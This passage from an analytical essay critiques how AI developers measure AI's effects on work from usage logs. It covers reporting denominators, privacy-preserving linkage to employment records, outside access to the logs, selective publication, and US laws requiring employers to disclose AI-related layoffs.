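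The word "expanding" describes a change over time, but the study has no data from before people used ChatGPT. Its baseline is O*NET's list of each occupation's traditional tasks. A human resources officer who makes a recruitment flyer with ChatGPT may have made one every year with a word processor. People also ask for help mostly with what they do badly. If she spends 38 hours a week on personnel work that she knows well and two hours on the flyer, all her messages could be about marketing even though it takes only 5 per cent of her time.

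The same problem affects the comparison by workplace size. Among people who send a typical number of messages, those in workspaces with two to five seats sent 18.9 per cent of their messages about work outside their occupation, compared with 16.3 per cent in workspaces with more than 100 seats. Chin and Richmond suggest that people in small firms turn to AI because they have no specialist to ask. That is plausible, but people in small firms have always done more varied work, so the gap may predate AI.

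Surveying the same workers about their tasks before and after they started using AI could prove the claim wrong. Older research gives a reason to doubt it. Chin and Richmond cite a study by Atalay and colleagues, which found that much of the long-run change in tasks before ChatGPT happened within existing job titles.

Chin and Richmond acknowledge most of these limits. They write that their results are descriptive, that they did not estimate AI's effect on employment or productivity, and that they can't tell how the same people would have divided their work without AI. Their results still show that many people use ChatGPT for tasks that official descriptions assign to somebody else, but they don't support the paper's subtitle.

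### Better reporting and what it costs

The easiest improvement would be to publish the denominator of each percentage. Iscenko and colleagues found that 14 per cent of conversations with Google's chat products were about work, and applied that share to the products' monthly users to estimate that between 135 and 260 million people use them for work. But a share of conversations can't be converted into a number of people. If 100 users hold 100 conversations each and 14 per cent of the total are about work, 14 people might talk only about work, or all 100 might talk about it occasionally. Google discards clusters with fewer than ten distinct users, so it can count users and could have directly counted those who use the products for work.

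Companies may resist publishing the number of users in each occupation because it is useful to competitors. The other denominator, the number of people who do the task without AI, has to come from a very large survey of workers.

A developer with both consumer and enterprise usage data can easily report the two separately. In its analysis of occupations, Google pooled its three sources and counted a request from a program the same as a conversation with a person, although 98.8 per cent of the API use it could classify was for work, compared with 13 per cent of use in the app and AI Mode. If contracts or missing logs prevent a developer from analysing business use, it can still publish the volume of that use. It could also offer customers its classifier to run on their own records and ask them to send back only totals. Few would volunteer without an incentive, and those who did might not be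 typical.

Developers should also show their results reweighted to match the workforce. Suppose 40 per cent of a platform's work conversations are about programming and the rest are about office work. If half of the programming conversations and a fifth of the office conversations are automation, the platform's overall rate is 32 per cent. If programmers are only 5 per cent of the workers in these two groups, the reweighted rate is 21.5 per cent. Neither figure is the rate for the whole workforce, because both leave out people who don't use AI. Developers should publish both, since reweighting can make a measure worse, as Yin and Ogut's exposure scores suggest.

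Developers should report a range instead of a single figure wherever a choice of method changes the result. Google did this once, in a footnote. Its employment data use broader occupational categories than its task data, so Iscenko and colleagues calculated the result under the least and most generous matching. They found that occupations with AI use in at least a quarter of their tasks cover 44 to 50 per cent of US employment. Ordinary margins of error would not show this uncertainty, because with 15 million interactions they are close to zero, while the choice of threshold can move a result by many points. Anthropic's estimates of productivity growth ran from 0.6 to about 5 percentage points a year, depending on the assumptions. The drawback of a range is mostly lost publicity, as journalists will quote whichever end makes the better story.

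### Linking logs to employment records

These steps improve the description of users, but a developer has to link its log to other records to find out what happened to them at work. OpenAI did this for *How People Use ChatGPT* by matching accounts to employment records in a secure environment that released results only for groups of at least 100 users.

In a typical arrangement, the provider and the holder of the employment records each load a file into a system that neither can browse. Software matches the files on a scrambled version of an identifier that appears in both, such as an email address. Researchers then submit queries and receive only totals or averages.

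A minimum group size alone does not protect people's privacy. Suppose a researcher asks for the average salary of 101 accountants and gets £40,000, then asks about the same group without one person and gets £39,900. Both groups are large enough, but 101 × £40,000 minus 100 × £39,900 is £50,000, which is the missing person's salary. The system must also block queries that overlap too closely, or add small random errors to its answers. Both protections make the results less precise, and rare occupations disappear from them.

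The choice of employment records matters more than the software. A file that covers only the provider's users can show their occupations and wages, but it gives no comparison group. If a statistical office matched the provider's accounts to a national register, like the ones in Denmark and Sweden, researchers could follow accountants who started using Claude and accountants who didn't, including those who later lost their jobs. The comparison would still be weaker evidence than an experiment, because some in the second group would be using ChatGPT instead, and people who take up AI differ from those who don't. The matching would also need a legal basis, since people who typed questions into a chatbot did not expect a government agency to learn that they had an account.

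### Who may study the logs

Outsiders cannot check most of the figures in these studies, because only the companies hold the conversations. Economists who doubt a government survey result can often apply for the underlying records, but for Google's automation rate they can only read the company's description of its method.

Providers give two main reasons for keeping the logs closed, privacy and trade secrets. Privacy is a strong reason not to hand over transcripts, which contain medical questions, quarrels and other people's letters. It is a much weaker reason to stop outsiders from querying a tool that returns only summaries of large groups, as Anthropic let three institutions do in its 2026 pilot. Trade secrets are harder to deal with. Figures on which industries use a product, and for what, would help a rival's sales team, and METR's experience with redactions suggests that the most informative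 evidence is often the most sensitive. Publishing after a delay, or in broad categories, would protect most of what is commercially valuable but give up the speed that makes logs attractive.

Companies have begun to work with selected outside researchers. In June 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened the Economic Research Exchange, where outside economists work on projects with its research team under agreed milestones, data governance and review. It asked for applications within a month and said it wanted credible, independent evidence. OpenAI also employs economists part-time as "economists in residence".

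These are improvements, and they give good economists data they could not get elsewhere. But OpenAI judges proposals partly by their fit with its own priorities, and it does not state in its announcement whether the review can block publication of a result. Independence depends mainly on who chooses the questions and who can block the results. It would be better for an outside panel to choose the projects and for the company to check results only for private information and trade secrets, within a fixed time, with a published note of anything it removed.

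### What companies choose to publish

Outside access matters more if companies hold back unwelcome results, as some former OpenAI staff reportedly believe theirs did. In December 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on AI's possible harm to the economy. According to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, WIRED's four anonymous sources said this had contributed to at least two members of the economic research team leaving.

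One of the two, Tom Cunningham, left in September 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) describes his growing frustration. He told colleagues in a parting message that the team was under pressure to act as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". He now works at METR, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*.

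OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the team's scope, and that the team's rigorous analysis helps the public understand where benefits and disruption are emerging. In a memo quoted in extracts from the story on Briefly, Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, argued that a company that puts AI into the world is expected "to take agency for the outcomes" and should build solutions as well as study problems.

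Outsiders can't settle this dispute, since the evidence would be studies that nobody published, but there is some evidence on each side. In October 2025 OpenAI's researchers presented their usage study as a sign that ChatGPT enhances jobs and does not replace them, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI researchers see current chatbot use supporting — not replacing — workers* (2025), although the study had left out the accounts that employers buy. But in 2026 Richmond, of OpenAI's economics team, classed 18 per cent of jobs as facing a relatively high short-term risk of automation, a figure that an advocacy department would be unlikely to choose.

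A company can mislead readers by publishing selectively, even if every paper it publishes is accurate. Suppose it runs ten studies, and six find that its product slows junior hiring while four find no effect. If it publishes only the four, readers will get the wrong picture of the evidence. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all face this temptation. The temptation isn't always to publish reassuring results, because a company selling automation to employers may also like a study in which its product does the work of many people.

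Statistical offices deal with the problem by announcing in advance what they will release and when. A developer could do the same by publishing a fixed set of tables in every edition and a list of the questions it has started to study. Google has not yet decided how often to update ATLAS, and Anthropic publishes its index regularly but with different methods and measures each time. Changing a measure often makes sense as products change, but the company should then print the old measure beside the new one for at least one edition.

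### Making employers disclose AI layoffs

If companies had to report the jobs they cut because of AI, anyone could compare a developer's claim about displacement with an official count. Several US governments are trying to create such a count.

| Measure | What employers report | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New York layoff notices | Whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to a mass layoff, and which technology | In force since March 2025 |
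| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | Whether a mass layoff is related to AI or other technological change | In force since October 2026 |
| California SB 951 | Notice to workers when AI is responsible for a mass layoff, relocation or termination; the state publishes quarterly totals | Starts in July 2027 |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act (federal) | Layoffs, unfilled positions, hiring and retraining due to AI, every quarter | Before both houses of Congress |

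Only New York has results so far. Under a law known as WARN, large employers there must file a notice before a mass layoff, and the state added a checkbox for automation to the form. By February 2026, more than 160 companies had filed notices, including Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, and none had ticked the box, according to HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026). Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, also reports no New York notice that cites AI.

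Employers give a very different impression elsewhere. Giella reports that the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 142,393 US job cuts that employers attributed to AI between January and November 2026. That was 21 per cent of all the cuts the firm recorded, and 2.6 times the number by the same point in 2025.

The National Law Review concludes that either AI is not contributing to mass layoffs in New York or businesses are not reporting it. The Challenger figures make underreporting more likely, but they also rely on employers' explanations. Executives can sound efficient by telling investors that AI is replacing staff, but ticking a box on a government form invites questions from regulators and unions. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that without clear guidance on what counts, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox".

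Even an honest employer would struggle to report AI layoffs accurately. Suppose a firm dismisses 100 people but would have dismissed 60 of them anyway because sales were weak. The federal bill, as CIO Dive described the draft, would ask for the number laid off "largely due to AI". The firm could justify answering 0, 40 or 100. New York's checkbox is even less precise, because one tick covers the whole layoff.

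Layoff notices also miss most of the effect that payroll studies have found, which comes through hiring. The furniture shop's six dismissals are too few to require a notice, and the bicycle shop dismissed nobody. The federal bill would also require companies to report positions they left unfilled because of AI, according to MeriTalk. Unfilled positions are the right thing to ask about, but managers would again be guessing how many people they would have hired without AI.

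New York's legislature has passed a broader measure, the AI Labor Information Act, which would require firms with more than 50 employees to report every year on how AI affects their hiring and business practices (Post Journal, *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement*, 2026). In late August the sponsors were still calling on Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it (New York State Senate, *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act*, 2026). In Congress, Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) said in April that he had urged the Labor Department, the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Census Bureau to collect more data themselves.

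For now, developers should not cite New York's zeros as evidence that AI is not displacing workers, and their critics should not cite the 142,393 as a count of jobs that AI destroyed. Governments would get better data by asking employers for facts that an inspector could check, such as when a firm began using an AI system, which team it serves, and how many employees and contractors that team had before and after. Statisticians could then compare those teams with similar ones at firms without the system, without asking managers to decide what caused a layoff.
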